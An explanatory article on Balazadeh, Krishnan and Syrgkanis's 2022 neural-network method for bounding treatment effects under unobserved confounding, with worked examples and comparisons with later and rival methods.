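# Rahul G. Krishnan's work on bounding treatment effects with generative models

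## Why some treatment effects can only be bounded

Rahul G. Krishnan is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on machine learning for medicine and on causal inference, the study of how to infer cause and effect from data. In *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects with Implicit Generative Models* (2022), Krishnan, his doctoral student Vahid Balazadeh, and Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford University present a method for finding the range of effects that a treatment might have. They train neural networks to reproduce a set of observational data, and look for the smallest and the largest effect that such a network can imply.

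Observational data record treatments that doctors and patients chose, whereas a randomized trial assigns treatments by chance. Researchers usually want to estimate the average treatment effect (ATE), the mean difference in outcome if everyone received one treatment level rather than another. For a drug, this could be the recovery rate if all patients took it minus the recovery rate if none did. Comparing people who took the drug with people who did not can give a badly wrong estimate if there is an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to the frailest patients and the records don't include frailty, a useful drug may look harmful.

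### A binary example

Suppose half the patients in a hospital's records took a drug, and 60% of them recovered, compared with 40% of those who didn't take it. The difference of 0.2 equals the average treatment effect (ATE) if the two groups would have recovered at the same rate under the same treatment. Without that assumption, the records still limit what the ATE can be.

If everyone had taken the drug, the half who did take it would contribute 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the overall recovery rate. The other half's recovery rate on the drug isn't in the records and could be anything from 0 to 1, so they would contribute between 0 and 0.5, and the overall rate would be between 0.3 and 0.8. If nobody had taken the drug, the untreated half would contribute 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the treated half an unknown amount between 0 and 0.5, so the overall rate would be between 0.2 and 0.7. The ATE therefore lies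 between 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The ATE could be at either end of the range. For example, it is −0.4 if every patient who took the drug would have recovered without it and no untreated patient would have recovered with it. That would be strange, but it is consistent with the hospital's records.

The econometrics blog post *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) traces this way of splitting an average into parts that data can and cannot reveal to a 1990 paper by the economist Charles Manski. For a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, Manski's interval is always 1 wide, because the missing outcomes are those the untreated would have had with treatment and those the treated would have had without it, and the two groups together make up the whole population. Without data, the ATE could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data cut the range in half. The interval still always includes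 zero, so showing that the drug helps on average requires some assumption.

### Models, graphs and the identified set

Balazadeh and colleagues write their assumptions as a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes and random noise. A causal graph is a diagram of this model in which arrows show which variables directly affect others, and dashed double-headed arrows mark hidden common causes. The user has to supply the graph, and the method assumes it is correct.

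To compute a treatment's effect in such a model, one replaces the equation that determines the treatment with a fixed value for everybody and leaves the other equations unchanged. The ATE is the average outcome at one fixed value minus the average at another. Two models can imply the same distribution of observable data but different ATEs.

The identified set contains all values of the effect that remain possible given the assumptions and unlimited data. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, define it as the set of effects found in all models that are compatible with the graph and reproduce the observed distribution. If every such model gives the same value, the data and the assumptions identify the effect. Otherwise, the task becomes partial identification, which means finding the set or at least its two ends,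 called tight or sharp bounds. In the hospital example, the identified set is the interval from −0.4 to 0.6. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), Francesca Molinari's survey of the field, describes the programme that Manski began as a shift of focus from points to sets. The analysis starts with what the data imply with almost no assumptions, and adds stronger assumptions later.

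### A continuous example

Many treatments come in doses. One of the simulated systems in the appendix to the 2022 paper has a continuous treatment T and outcome Y:

T = 0.5Z + 3U + noise

Y = T − 6U + noise

Z, U and both noise terms are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. T could represent a dose, Y a health score and U the severity of an unrecorded illness. Raising the dose by one unit raises the score by one unit, so the true effect is +1. But sicker patients get higher doses and also have lower scores.

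Regressing Y on T gives a slope equal to the covariance of T and Y divided by the variance of T. The variance is 0.25 + 9 + 1 = 10.25 and the covariance is 10.25 − 6 × 3 = −7.75, so the slope is about −0.76. The treatment therefore appears harmful even though it helps.

Suppose the analyst now allows for a hidden confounder of any strength but still assumes that the equations are linear. If the records contain only T and Y, every slope is possible. For any proposed effect b, the rest of the outcome, Y − bT, will generally correlate with T, and a hidden confounder of suitable strength would produce exactly that correlation. A model in which the dose has no effect fits the records as well as the true model does, and so does one in which each unit of dose adds fifty points.

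The variable Z shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. A variable with these properties is called an instrument. *A Comparison of Three Methods of Mendelian Randomization* gives two medical examples: the random group assignment in a trial where some patients do not comply, and a genetic variant associated with a risk factor. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, a guide for medical researchers, uses a physician's prescriptions for earlier patients, which can predict what the next patient will get. Because Z is an instrument in the simulated system, Y − bT must be uncorrelated with it. Z has a covariance of 0.5 with both Y and T, so 0.5 − 0.5b = 0, and the only solution is b = 1, the true effect.

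This exact answer requires linearity as well as the instrument. Kilbertus, Kusner and Silva, in *A Class of Algorithms for General Instrumental Variable Models* (2020), point out that much of the instrumental-variable literature relies on a somewhat weaker assumption, that the outcome is some function of the treatment plus a separate error term. Under regularity conditions, this assumption also identifies the effect, but no diagnostic test can check it. It fails whenever the hidden factor changes how well the treatment works, as in a companion system in the 2022 appendix, where Y = 0.3T² − 1.5TU + noise. Kilbertus and colleagues note that if the treatment is continuous and the equations are unrestricted, even the bounds are vacuous, with or without an instrument. Fairly weak conditions, such as requiring the equations to have only finitely many jumps, are enough to make the bounds informative.

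So the same system yields −0.76, 1, or no information, depending on what the analyst assumes. A graph alone therefore does not determine whether an effect is identifiable. Balazadeh and colleagues class the instrument graph as non-identifiable, which is true when the equations are unrestricted but not when they are known to be linear.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The more an analyst assumes, the stronger the conclusions become and the less reason there is to believe them. Some assumptions narrow the interval without reducing it to a single value. In a binary example from the online tutorial *Partial Identification*, the no-assumption interval runs from −0.298 to 0.702. A mild cap on the hidden confounder's entropy, which limits how much it can vary, shrinks the interval to between −0.228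 and 0.454. The narrower interval is an improvement only if there is a reason to believe the cap holds.

The choice of assumptions has changed conclusions in medicine. Studies that assumed no unobserved confounding had found that right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure, increased 30-day mortality among intensive-care patients. According to *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science*, Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed for any amount of such confounding, relied on an instrument, and found either no effect or a protective one. Their result depends on the instrument being valid, which requires that it share no hidden causes with the outcome and affect the outcome only through the treatment. These conditions generally need support from medical knowledge because the data cannot confirm them.

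### What more data can and cannot do

In the hospital example, the lower end of the interval is minus the share of patients who either took the drug and did not recover or recovered without it. This share is 40%, but an analyst has to estimate it from a sample. The standard error is about 0.05 with 100 patients and about 0.005 with 10,000. A larger sample makes the estimates of the two ends more precise, but the width of the interval is still 1.

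In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2022) traces the distinction between statistical uncertainty and identification problems to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 separated problems caused by the variability of finite samples from limits that would remain "even from an infinite number of observations". More data of the same kind reduces statistical uncertainty but doesn't resolve an identification problem, which can be reduced only with stronger assumptions or a different kind of data, such as a measurement of the confounder or a randomized trial. A bound on an effect is therefore not a confidence interval, although both are written as ranges. With more patients, a confidence interval around the slope of −0.76 would get steadily narrower while excluding the true value of +1.

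The 2022 paper deliberately uses "partial identification" to cover both effects that the data cannot pin down even in principle and uncertainty from finite samples. A footnote acknowledges that the term has nothing to do with sampling uncertainty in the literature, and says the paper will "abuse the terminology." The reason is practical, since a clinician with a finite dataset faces both problems at once, and even an identifiable effect can be hard to estimate when some kinds of patient almost never receive some treatments. As a result, an interval from the paper's method can be wide for either reason. The width should shrink to zero as data accumulate if the graph identifies the effect. Otherwise some of it will remain, and a reader can't tell how much from the interval alone.

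### Earlier ways of computing bounds

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl showed in the 1990s how to compute tight bounds exactly when the instrument, treatment and outcome are all yes-or-no variables. One example is a trial that randomly assigns patients to take a drug or not, where some patients disobey. However complicated the hidden factors are, a patient can respond to the assignment in only four ways: always take the drug, never take it, obey, or do the opposite. A patient can also respond to the drug itself in four ways: recover with or without it, recover in neither case, recover only with it, or recover only without it. This makes sixteen types of patient, and the only unknowns are their shares of the population.

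Each proportion observed in the trial is a sum of these shares. For example, the proportion of patients assigned to the drug who took it and recovered is the total share of patients who would recover with the drug and who either follow their assignment or always take the drug. Random assignment guarantees that the shares are the same in both arms. The ATE is the share of patients who recover only with the drug minus the share who recover only without it. Finding the smallest and largest ATE that fit the data is therefore a linear program, an optimization problem that computers solve routinely. When all the variables are binary, the bounds also have explicit formulas. *Analysis approaches to address treatment nonadherence in pragmatic trials with point-treatment settings* gives them in full, with the lower bound as the largest of eight expressions and the upper bound as the smallest of eight.

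A cruder calculation shows why an instrument helps. Suppose that 20% of the patients in each arm don't follow their assignment. In the arm assigned to the drug, the outcome on the drug is unknown only for the 20% who did not take it. In the other arm, the outcome without the drug is unknown only for the 20% who took it anyway. The interval for the average effect is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 wide, compared with 1 without the instrument. Balazadeh and colleagues reuse a simulated trial of this sort in which the tight bounds are −0.55 and −0.15, so the effect must be negative.

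Weak instruments narrow the bounds much less. *Nonparametric bounds in two‐sample summary‐data Mendelian randomization* reports that many genetic variants have too little influence on the risk factor to give bounds that exclude zero. Its analysis failed to detect strong causal effects in either of its two real-data examples. The paper also used a harder kind of data, in which the instrument's links to the treatment and to the outcome come from separate groups of people.

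When a causal graph has several independent hidden factors, the observed probabilities involve products of unknown shares, so the linear program becomes a polynomial one. In 2021, two research groups proposed general methods of this kind for any causal graph whose variables take a small number of values. The bounds are tight, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of values because the number of response types does. A two-level treatment and a two-level outcome allow four types of response to treatment, while ten dose levels and a ten-point health score allow ten billion. Software can now produce certified bounds that improve the longer it runs, but Zhu and colleagues still describe the computation as growing rapidly and say the search may fail to converge on complex problems.

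A continuous dose allows infinitely many response types, so no linear program can list them all. Florian Gunsilius adapted the linear-programming idea by sampling response curves at random, but Kilbertus and colleagues found this often unstable and instead restricted the curves to weighted sums of a few fixed shapes. Both methods apply only to instrument graphs. A 2021 method based on neural networks could handle other graphs, but its convergence proof covered only the instrument case. When Balazadeh and colleagues began their work, no method for continuous treatments both accepted a general causal graph and had a proof, even for linear models, that its bounds were tight.

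## How the 2022 method finds its bounds

Balazadeh and colleagues turn the definition of the identified set into a search over neural networks that respect the causal graph. If θ stands for a network's adjustable parameters, P(θ) for the distribution of the data it generates, P(n) for the records of n patients, and α for a small tolerance, the problem is:

minimize, then maximize, effect(θ) subject to W(P(θ), P(n)) ≤ α

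W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The two solutions would be the tight bounds if the data were unlimited, α were 0, and the networks could represent every model compatible with the graph.

### Networks built on the causal graph

The networks, called neural causal models, come from *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Each variable has its own network, whose inputs are the variable's direct causes in the graph and noise terms drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Variables with a hidden common cause share a noise term. In the instrument graph, one network generates the instrument Z from its own noise, a second generates the treatment T from Z and a shared noise term, and a third generates the outcome Y from T and the same noise term. Z can affect Y only through T because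 the network for Y doesn't receive Z as an input.

The response curve shows the outcome expected at each treatment level if that level were imposed. The method computes one point on the curve by fixing the treatment network's output at a given level and averaging the outcome over many draws of noise.

Xia and colleagues proved that these networks are flexible enough to match any structural causal model whose variables each take a finite number of values. Some network with the same graph implies the same observational data and the same effect for every intervention. But they also proved that, without the constraints of a graph, matching the observational data almost never guarantees that a network gives the right effects. They therefore trained one network to make the effect as small as possible and another to make it as large as possible, and declared the effect identifiable if the gap between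 them was below a threshold. Balazadeh and colleagues instead report the interval between the smallest and largest effects.

The change to continuous variables creates two difficulties. First, Xia and colleagues fitted their networks by maximizing the probability of the records, which is easy to compute for discrete variables. With continuous variables, the network is an implicit generative model, which turns random noise into samples without giving a formula for their probability, so it has to be fitted by comparing its samples with the records. Second, the proof of flexibility relies on the variables being discrete. Balazadeh and colleagues don't extend the proof, and instead assume that the true system is one of the networks they search.

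### Measuring the fit

The Wasserstein distance suits this comparison because it measures how far apart two samples are, even if they have no points in common. If a network generated exactly the right data except that every health score was 0.1 too high, the distance would be 0.1.

One way to calculate the Wasserstein distance is to train a second network, a critic, to find the function whose average differs most between real and generated data, subject to a limit on the function's slope. That difference equals the distance. This is adversarial training, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), and the 2021 neural-network method for bounding effects uses it. The generator is trained to reduce the distance and change the treatment effect while the critic's measurement of the distance keeps changing. Balazadeh and colleagues found that this made the bounds unstable, and tests in *Stochastic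 Causal Programming for Bounding Treatment Effects* (2022) also showed sharp jumps in the adversarial bounds. When Zhu and colleagues gave the 2021 method wider networks, its error increased. They attribute this to the critic becoming so strong that the generator stopped learning.

The 2022 method instead uses the Sinkhorn divergence, which approximates the Wasserstein distance without a critic, so there is only one set of networks to train. The divergence matches generated points with real ones directly, but spreads each point's probability over several nearby partners rather than assigning it all to one. It therefore changes smoothly as the generated points move, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it.

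### Why maximizing the effect directly fails

The ATE between two doses depends on the response curve at only those two doses. When the treatment is continuous, hardly any patients receive exactly either dose, so a flexible network can change the curve there with almost no effect on how well it fits the data.

Suppose Y = T + noise, where T follows a standard normal distribution and there is no confounding. The ATE between T = −1 and T = 1 is 2. Adding a triangular spike to the response curve, centred on T = 1 with a height of 5 and a half-width of 0.01, raises the expected outcome at T = 1 from 1 to 6, so the ATE rises to 7. Only about 0.5% of patients have doses inside the spike, and their outcomes rise by 2.5 on average. The spike therefore shifts the data distribution by at most about 0.005 × 2.5 ≈ 0.012.

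A spike of the same height and a tenth of the width would shift the distribution by only 0.0012 and still raise the ATE to 7. Collecting more data and tightening α therefore doesn't solve the problem if the network can produce thinner spikes. In a finite dataset, the spike may even fit between recorded doses. Balazadeh and colleagues point out that a curve could then match every record exactly and imply an ATE of any size. The effect in this example is identifiable, so the useless bounds come entirely from the search. Any confounding would add further uncertainty.

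Balazadeh and colleagues assume that the response curve has a continuous and bounded slope, but they don't specify the bound. The spike would satisfy this assumption if its corners were slightly rounded, even with a slope of about 500.

### From effects to average slopes

Their solution is to optimize slopes. The uniform average treatment derivative (UATD) is the average slope of the response curve between two treatment levels, with equal weight on every level in between. The slopes between t₀ and d add up to the total change in the curve, so

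UATD = ATE / (d − t₀)

In the example, the gap between the doses is 2. The UATD is 1 for the straight line and 3.5 for the curve with the spike. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which curve has the largest value, so replacing the ATE with the UATD achieves nothing by itself. Balazadeh and colleagues note that one would expect the same problems with both quantities.

The improvement comes from also giving some weight to slopes outside the interval. The spike rises by 5 just before T = 1 and falls by 5 just after it. The UATD includes only the rise. If the weights extend beyond T = 1, the fall counts too and cancels much of the rise.

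To produce such weights, the method draws doses from a normal distribution centred on the middle of the interval, with a standard deviation of half the interval's width. It then replaces each draw that lands inside the interval with a uniform draw from the interval. In the example, this gives a weight of 0.341 per unit of dose inside the interval and 0.242 just outside it. The spike adds 5 × 0.341 − 5 × 0.242 ≈ 0.5 to the objective, compared with 2.5 under the UATD.

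| Quantity maximized | Straight line | With the spike |
|---|---|---|
| ATE from −1 to 1 | 2 | 7 |
| UATD | 1 | 3.5 |
| Average slope, uniform weights with normal tails | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average slope, normal weights throughout | 1 | 1.01 |

The spike still gains 0.5 because the weights drop abruptly at the edge of the interval. This gain depends on the spike's height and barely on its width, so in principle a taller, thinner spike could raise the objective without limit. If the weights changed smoothly, the gain would depend on the spike's area, and making the spike taller and proportionally thinner would not increase it. Balazadeh and colleagues call for smooth weights in their main text, but the sampling procedure in their appendix produces the abrupt drop. In practice, they measure slopes over a small finite step, which reduces the gain from spikes narrower than the step. Networks of limited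 size may also be unable to learn such spikes.

### What the smoothing assumes

The extra weights favour curves that don't turn sharply at the ends of the interval. They therefore act as a smoothness assumption, which accounts for at least part of the narrowing of the bounds.

This can also rule out plausible curves. Suppose the data are compatible with two response curves. The first rises by 3 between T = −1 and T = 1 and then falls by 3 between T = 1 and T = 2, as it might for a drug that becomes toxic at high doses. The second rises by 2 between T = −1 and T = 1 and is flat elsewhere. The largest possible ATE is 3. But with the weights above, the first curve scores 0.62 and the second 0.68, so the search would return the second curve and give an upper bound of 2. If the first curve were correct, the interval would miss the true effect.

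Balazadeh and colleagues describe the choice of weights as a trade-off between the regularity of the response curve and approximation error. Nearly uniform weights keep the objective close to the ATE, but allow irregular curves and give less informative bounds. Moving weight outside the interval makes the curves smoother but the objective less like the ATE. In their example with 5,000 samples from the same system, Y = T + noise, wider weights produce visibly smoother curves. They list the approximation among the method's limitations and advise caution when relationships are nonlinear or irregular.

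Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable when the treatment is continuous, but this one is hard to judge. A doctor may be able to say whether one more milligram could plausibly change a blood pressure reading by 20 points. It is much harder to say whether a set of weights on slopes outside the interval is reasonable, or how far the weights have moved the bounds. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment*, instead put an explicit limit on how steep the networks' functions can be.

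### The two-phase algorithm

In the first phase, the algorithm fits the networks to the data without using the treatment effect. The networks generate a dataset as large as the real one, and a gradient step adjusts their parameters to reduce the Sinkhorn divergence between the two. Training continues until the divergence on separate validation data hasn't improved for 30 rounds. The algorithm then sets α to the lowest divergence reached on the training data.

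The second phase starts from the fitted networks and alternates between two kinds of step. One changes the parameters to reduce the average slope for the lower bound, or to increase it for the upper bound. The other reduces the Sinkhorn divergence to restore the fit. The algorithm estimates each slope by imposing a dose and a slightly higher dose with the same noise, then dividing the change in outcome by the change in dose. A multiplier sets the importance of the fit relative to the effect. It grows when the divergence exceeds α and shrinks when the divergence is below α.

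The optimization can stop at different solutions from different random starting parameters, so Balazadeh and colleagues repeat it. In each run, they take the most extreme effect from any step that satisfied the constraint. For the ATE, they run each search five times and report the smallest and largest values.

### How large should the tolerance be?

The theory requires α to be at least as large as the distance between the records and the true distribution. Otherwise the search may exclude the true model, and nothing guarantees that the interval contains the true effect.

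In the spike example with 5,000 patients, a random point from the true distribution lies on average about 0.035 from the nearest record. The Wasserstein distance between the records and the true distribution must therefore be at least about 0.035, which is roughly three times the shift that the spike causes. A tolerance that is safe in theory is thus large enough to allow spikes, which makes the smoothing more important.

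The lowest training loss instead measures how closely the networks can match this particular sample, and flexible networks can match a sample more closely than the true distribution does. The loss also varies by chance from step to step because the generated data are random, so taking the minimum favors steps where the loss happened to be low. Both effects lower α and could make the interval too narrow. Imperfect training raises α, and taking the extremes of several runs widens the interval, but there's no reason to expect these errors to cancel.

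Balazadeh and colleagues mention other ways to choose α, such as using known rates at which samples approach the true distribution, or knowledge of how noisy the measurements are. In a test with artificial measurement error, they multiply the lowest loss by heuristically chosen factors between 1.2 and 1.7. Tan and colleagues find the best-fitting model, then measure its distance from 50 random subsamples of the data. They set α to the 95th percentile of these distances, which makes at least some allowance for sampling error.

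A very small α also makes the optimization harder, because almost any change to the effect breaks the constraint. Zhu and colleagues found that training became unreliable when the fit had to be nearly exact. For discrete data, they instead solve several easier problems that put more weight on the effect, and extrapolate the results to an exact fit.

### The convergence theorem

Theorem 1 concerns the average treatment derivative, which is the average slope of the response curve at the doses that patients received. It applies when the data come from a linear structural causal model and the search covers only linear models. As the number of patients grows, the smallest and largest average slopes that satisfy the constraint converge to the tight bounds. Corollary 1 extends the result to the ATE. In a linear model, the slope is the same everywhere, so the ATE is the slope multiplied by the gap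 between the doses.

The proof for the lower bound has three steps:

1. As the sample grows, the records approach the true distribution, so α can shrink to zero while still including it. Any sequence of models that satisfies the constraint must then generate data that approach the true distribution too.
2. Every model that reproduces the true distribution exactly satisfies the constraint. The lower bound from the search can therefore never be above the true lower bound.
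3. Suppose the lower bound from the search stayed below the true one by some fixed amount, however large the sample. The parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of the solutions converges to a limit. The effect and the generated distribution both change continuously with the parameters. The limit would therefore reproduce the true distribution exactly and have an effect below the true lower bound, which is impossible.

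The theorem assumes that the user's causal graph is correct, all the equations are linear, the hidden noise is uniform, the parameters are bounded, and α always includes the true distribution. It also assumes that the search finds the best solution, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

A flexible network can reshape uniform noise into other distributions, so starting from uniform noise does not limit it. But a linear equation can only scale and add its noise terms, and a finite sum of uniform variables is never exactly normal. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore does not cover the linear simulations with normal noise that Balazadeh and colleagues use to test the method. This is easy to fix, because the proof would work equally well for normal noise if the networks used it too.

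The restriction to linear equations matters more. A straight response curve can't contain a spike, and its slopes are all equal, so changing their weights has no effect. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the smoothing works, because it covers only systems that don't need smoothing. The compactness argument would also apply to nonlinear networks of a fixed size with bounded parameters, but only if the true system were exactly one of those networks. Tan and colleagues later proved a result for networks that grow with the data.

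Even for linear systems, the theorem's bounds may not be interesting. As in the earlier linear example, the identified set is a single point if there is a relevant instrument (one that shifts the treatment). If the records cover only a confounded treatment and outcome, the set contains every slope, and the ends of the interval depend on the limits the analyst placed on the parameters. The theorem is correct in both cases, but the data do not determine an interval with two separate, finite ends in either one.

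## How accurate the bounds are

Theorem 1 covers only linear systems, so the argument for using the method on other data depends on experiments. Balazadeh and colleagues mostly use simulated data, because checking an interval requires knowing the true effect.

### Tests on simulated data

The simulations use four kinds of causal graph. In a back-door graph, the records include every common cause of the treatment and the outcome, so adjusting for them identifies the effect. In a front-door graph, a hidden confounder affects the treatment and the outcome, but the effect can still be identified because the treatment acts only through a recorded intermediate variable that the confounder doesn't affect. The effect can't be identified without further assumptions in the instrument graph or the "leaky mediation" graph, in which the treatment acts through recorded variables that share hidden causes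 with the outcome.

One set of tests bounds the average slope of the response curve at the doses patients received, using 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 records. For each sample size, Balazadeh and colleagues ran the search from ten random starting points, kept the five runs with the lowest tolerance α, and used the smallest and largest slopes from those runs as the bounds. With more records, the intervals for a linear back-door system and a nonlinear front-door system narrowed toward the true slope. The intervals for linear instrument and leaky-mediation systems also contained the true slope.

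The widths of those last two intervals are harder to judge because there is no correct width to compare them with. As in the earlier instrument example, the correct interval is a single point if the equations are linear and unbounded if they are unrestricted. The search used networks with two to five hidden layers, so it was not limited to linear equations, and the width of each interval depends on how irregular a curve the networks and the training procedure allow.

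In a second set of tests, Balazadeh and colleagues bound the average treatment effect (ATE) at ten doses in each of six systems, with 5,000 records. The reference dose is the highest or lowest in the data, where records are scarce. They report that their intervals contained the true effects. Each interval takes the extremes of five runs, and more runs could only widen it, so it has no fixed confidence level. The tests do not estimate how often the intervals would miss the true effect in repeated studies.

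The paper's appendix swaps the labels of the two back-door systems. The main text describes a linear system with three covariates and a quadratic system in which the covariate and the treatment interact. In the appendix, the system labelled "linear" has the outcome Y = 0.5T² − TX + noise, and the one labelled "nonlinear" has three covariates and the outcome Y = 3X₁ + X₂ − 0.5X₃ + 3T + noise.

### Comparison with two rival methods

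The closest competing method is the 2021 adversarial method by Yaowei Hu and colleagues, which optimizes the average treatment effect directly. In four systems, its bounds were loose and unstable, and sometimes missed the true effect. The 2022 method gave narrower intervals that contained the true effect.

The 2022 method replaces both the critic and the objective, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. Balazadeh and colleagues test the objective separately in one example, a linear back-door system where optimizing the ATE gave an uninformative interval and optimizing slopes gave a much narrower one. The comparison also favors the newer method because Balazadeh and colleagues tuned their own networks for each graph but ran the adversarial method with its default settings. Zhu and colleagues later found those defaults "very unstable" on discrete data, and greatly improved the method's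 accuracy by tuning it. Some of the adversarial method's poor performance in 2022 may therefore be due to its settings.

The other comparison method comes from *Stochastic Causal Programming for Bounding Treatment Effects*, by Padh and colleagues. It builds response curves as weighted sums of fixed basis functions and matches only the means, variances and covariances of the data. For this comparison, Balazadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict the outcome from the treatment and used the outputs of its last hidden layer as the basis functions. Padh and colleagues' method gave tighter bounds than the 2022 method in the linear instrument system with strong confounding, but its bounds did not contain the true response curve in a nonlinear instrument system.

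Balazadeh and colleagues blame the fixed basis functions, which may be unable to form the true curve. This is a risk in general, but it may not fully explain the failure here. The nonlinear system has the outcome Y = 0.3T² − 1.5TU + noise, so its true response curve is 0.3t². Because of confounding, a regression of Y on T would give about 0.23t² instead. The two curves differ only in scale, so basis functions that can form one can also form the other. If a network predicts the outcome well, its last layer can form the regression curve, and therefore the true curve. The failure would then have to come from using only some of that layer's outputs, or from another part of the method.

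### Checks with binary variables

Balazadeh and colleagues also ran their method on the binary trial with disobedient patients, whose exact bounds are available:

| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bounds | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| 2022 method | −0.5629 | −0.0821 |

The true effect is −0.25. The computed interval contains the whole identified set and is about 20% wider, with most of the excess at the upper end. It still excludes zero, so an analyst would correctly conclude that the treatment lowers the outcome.

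In a binary front-door system, where the effect is identifiable, the method gave an interval from 0.4374 to 0.5322. The paper lists the true ATE as 0.5085, but the equations in its appendix imply an ATE of about −0.05 and a probability of 0.5 that the outcome occurs if nobody gets the treatment. Unless the printed equations are wrong, the reported figures look like bounds on an outcome probability rather than on an ATE. In either case, an interval 0.095 wide is wide for an identifiable quantity, since the standard error of a simple proportion with 5,000 records is at most 0.007.

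Both checks use a binary treatment, which has no slopes, so the method optimizes the ATE directly. The checks therefore test the networks, the measurement of fit and the search, but not the smoothing that is meant to make the method work for continuous doses.

### Noisy covariates

The test closest to real data uses a set of emails from the 2019 data challenge of the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference. The treatment is whether an email contains more than a certain number of capital letters, and the outcome is whether it is spam. Twenty-two covariates record how often particular words appear. The challenge organizers built the data-generating process from real emails, so the true effect is known.

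Adjusting for the covariates identifies the effect, but Balazadeh and colleagues made this harder by adding random errors to the covariates. The errors had means from 0.1 to 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5 or 1 across five noise levels. With 2,000 emails and results averaged over ten runs, the intervals contained the true effect at every level and got wider as the noise increased.

The bounds widened partly because Balazadeh and colleagues set α by hand and raised it as the noise increased. The test shows that the method can allow for measurement error if the analyst chooses a suitable α, but not how to choose one when the size of the error is unknown, as it usually is with medical records.

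### Close fits with the wrong effect

In their 2024 follow-up to the 2022 paper, Tan and colleagues show that a model can fit the data more and more closely while its ATE estimate stays wrong, even if the effect is identifiable.

Their counterexample has a yes-or-no treatment, one recorded covariate X, such as a lab result, and no hidden confounding. Half the patients have X = −1, and treatment raises their average outcome by 1. The other half have X = 0, and their average outcome is 3/5 with treatment and 1/3 without it. The ATE is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × (3/5 − 1/3) = 19/30, or about 0.63.

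A false model could split the patients with X = 0 into two equal groups. In one, X stays at 0, half the patients are treated and the average outcome is 0. In the other, X is slightly higher, at δ, three quarters of the patients are treated and the average outcome is 1. Treatment has no effect in either group. But if δ is too small to notice, treated patients seem to do better, because a larger share of them comes from the group with good outcomes. The average outcome is 3/5 for treated patients and 1/3 for untreated patients, exactly as in the true system.

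The ATE in the false model is only 1/2, because treatment helps nobody except the patients with X = −1. The last decimal places of the lab result in effect encode a confounder in this model. The Wasserstein distance between the two models' data is at most δ/2, so shrinking δ makes the fit as close as one likes but leaves the ATE at the incorrect value of 1/2.

The smoothing in the 2022 method can't prevent this, because it acts on how the outcome changes with the dose. Here the treatment is binary, and the outcome changes too sharply with the covariate. The spam data also have a binary treatment and continuous covariates.

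### What the consistency theorem promises

In the false model, the average outcome rises from 0 to 1 as X rises from 0 to δ, a slope of 1/δ. Tan and colleagues exclude such models by limiting the networks' Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit change in its inputs.

Tan and colleagues' theorem assumes that the causal graph is correct, all variables are bounded, the hidden factors have reasonably regular distributions, and no equation in the true system is steeper than some constant L. The networks grow with the amount of data, while α shrinks at a suitable rate. The networks for the equations may be somewhat steeper than L, because Tan and colleagues can only show that networks are flexible enough when they are allowed this extra steepness. For an equation with four inputs and one output, the limit on the network's steepness is 2L.

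As the number of records goes to infinity, the theorem then guarantees with probability 1 that any value the computed lower bound keeps returning to lies between

- the smallest effect in any model that reproduces the data exactly and respects the looser steepness limit, and
- the true effect.

The upper bound has the corresponding guarantee. Neither bound necessarily converges to a single value, but both converge to the effect if it is identifiable under the looser limit.

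The theorem states only that the interval is valid, not that it covers the whole identified set. But several models may produce the same data, and the guarantee holds whichever of them is true. In the limit, the interval must therefore contain the effect in every such model that meets the theorem's conditions.

The guarantee is far from what an analyst needs. An analyst can't learn L from the data, and setting it too low can exclude the true system. The theorem also assumes that the search finds the best solution, and it doesn't specify how many records are enough. Tan and colleagues give a rate at which the error shrinks, but only for systems where there is no hidden confounding and every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment level. If the hidden factors are one-dimensional and the networks generate as many records as the real dataset has, the guaranteed error shrinks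 roughly as n^(−1/6), so halving it would take about 64 times as many patients. This is a worst case, and actual errors may shrink faster.

### Tests of the steepness limit

Tan and colleagues trained networks on their counterexample with and without the limit. The two versions gave similar intervals with medium-sized networks. With networks of only three units, the limit made the intervals narrower but slightly biased. Gradient descent therefore doesn't readily find the misleading models that the counterexample proves to exist. Double machine learning, a standard way to estimate identifiable effects, did better than both versions.

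They also compared their method with Autobounds, a program by Guilherme Duarte and colleagues that computes certified bounds for discrete variables. In a trial with binary variables, where some patients did not follow their assigned treatment, the correct bounds on the effect were −0.45 and −0.04. Over ten runs with 5,000 records, Autobounds averaged −0.45 to −0.05 and the neural method averaged −0.49 to 0.05. The neural method's average bounds were each off by less than 0.1, but the interval between them included zero, so an analyst could not tell from it that the effect was negative.

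Another test had a binary treatment but a continuous instrument and outcome, with a true effect of 3. Autobounds can't handle continuous variables, so Tan and colleagues divided each into eight bins. Both methods' intervals contained the true effect in all 50 runs. The neural intervals averaged 2.49 to 3.24, compared with 1.40 to 3.48 for Autobounds. Tan and colleagues consider the narrower interval an advantage and suggest that binning made the Autobounds interval too wide.

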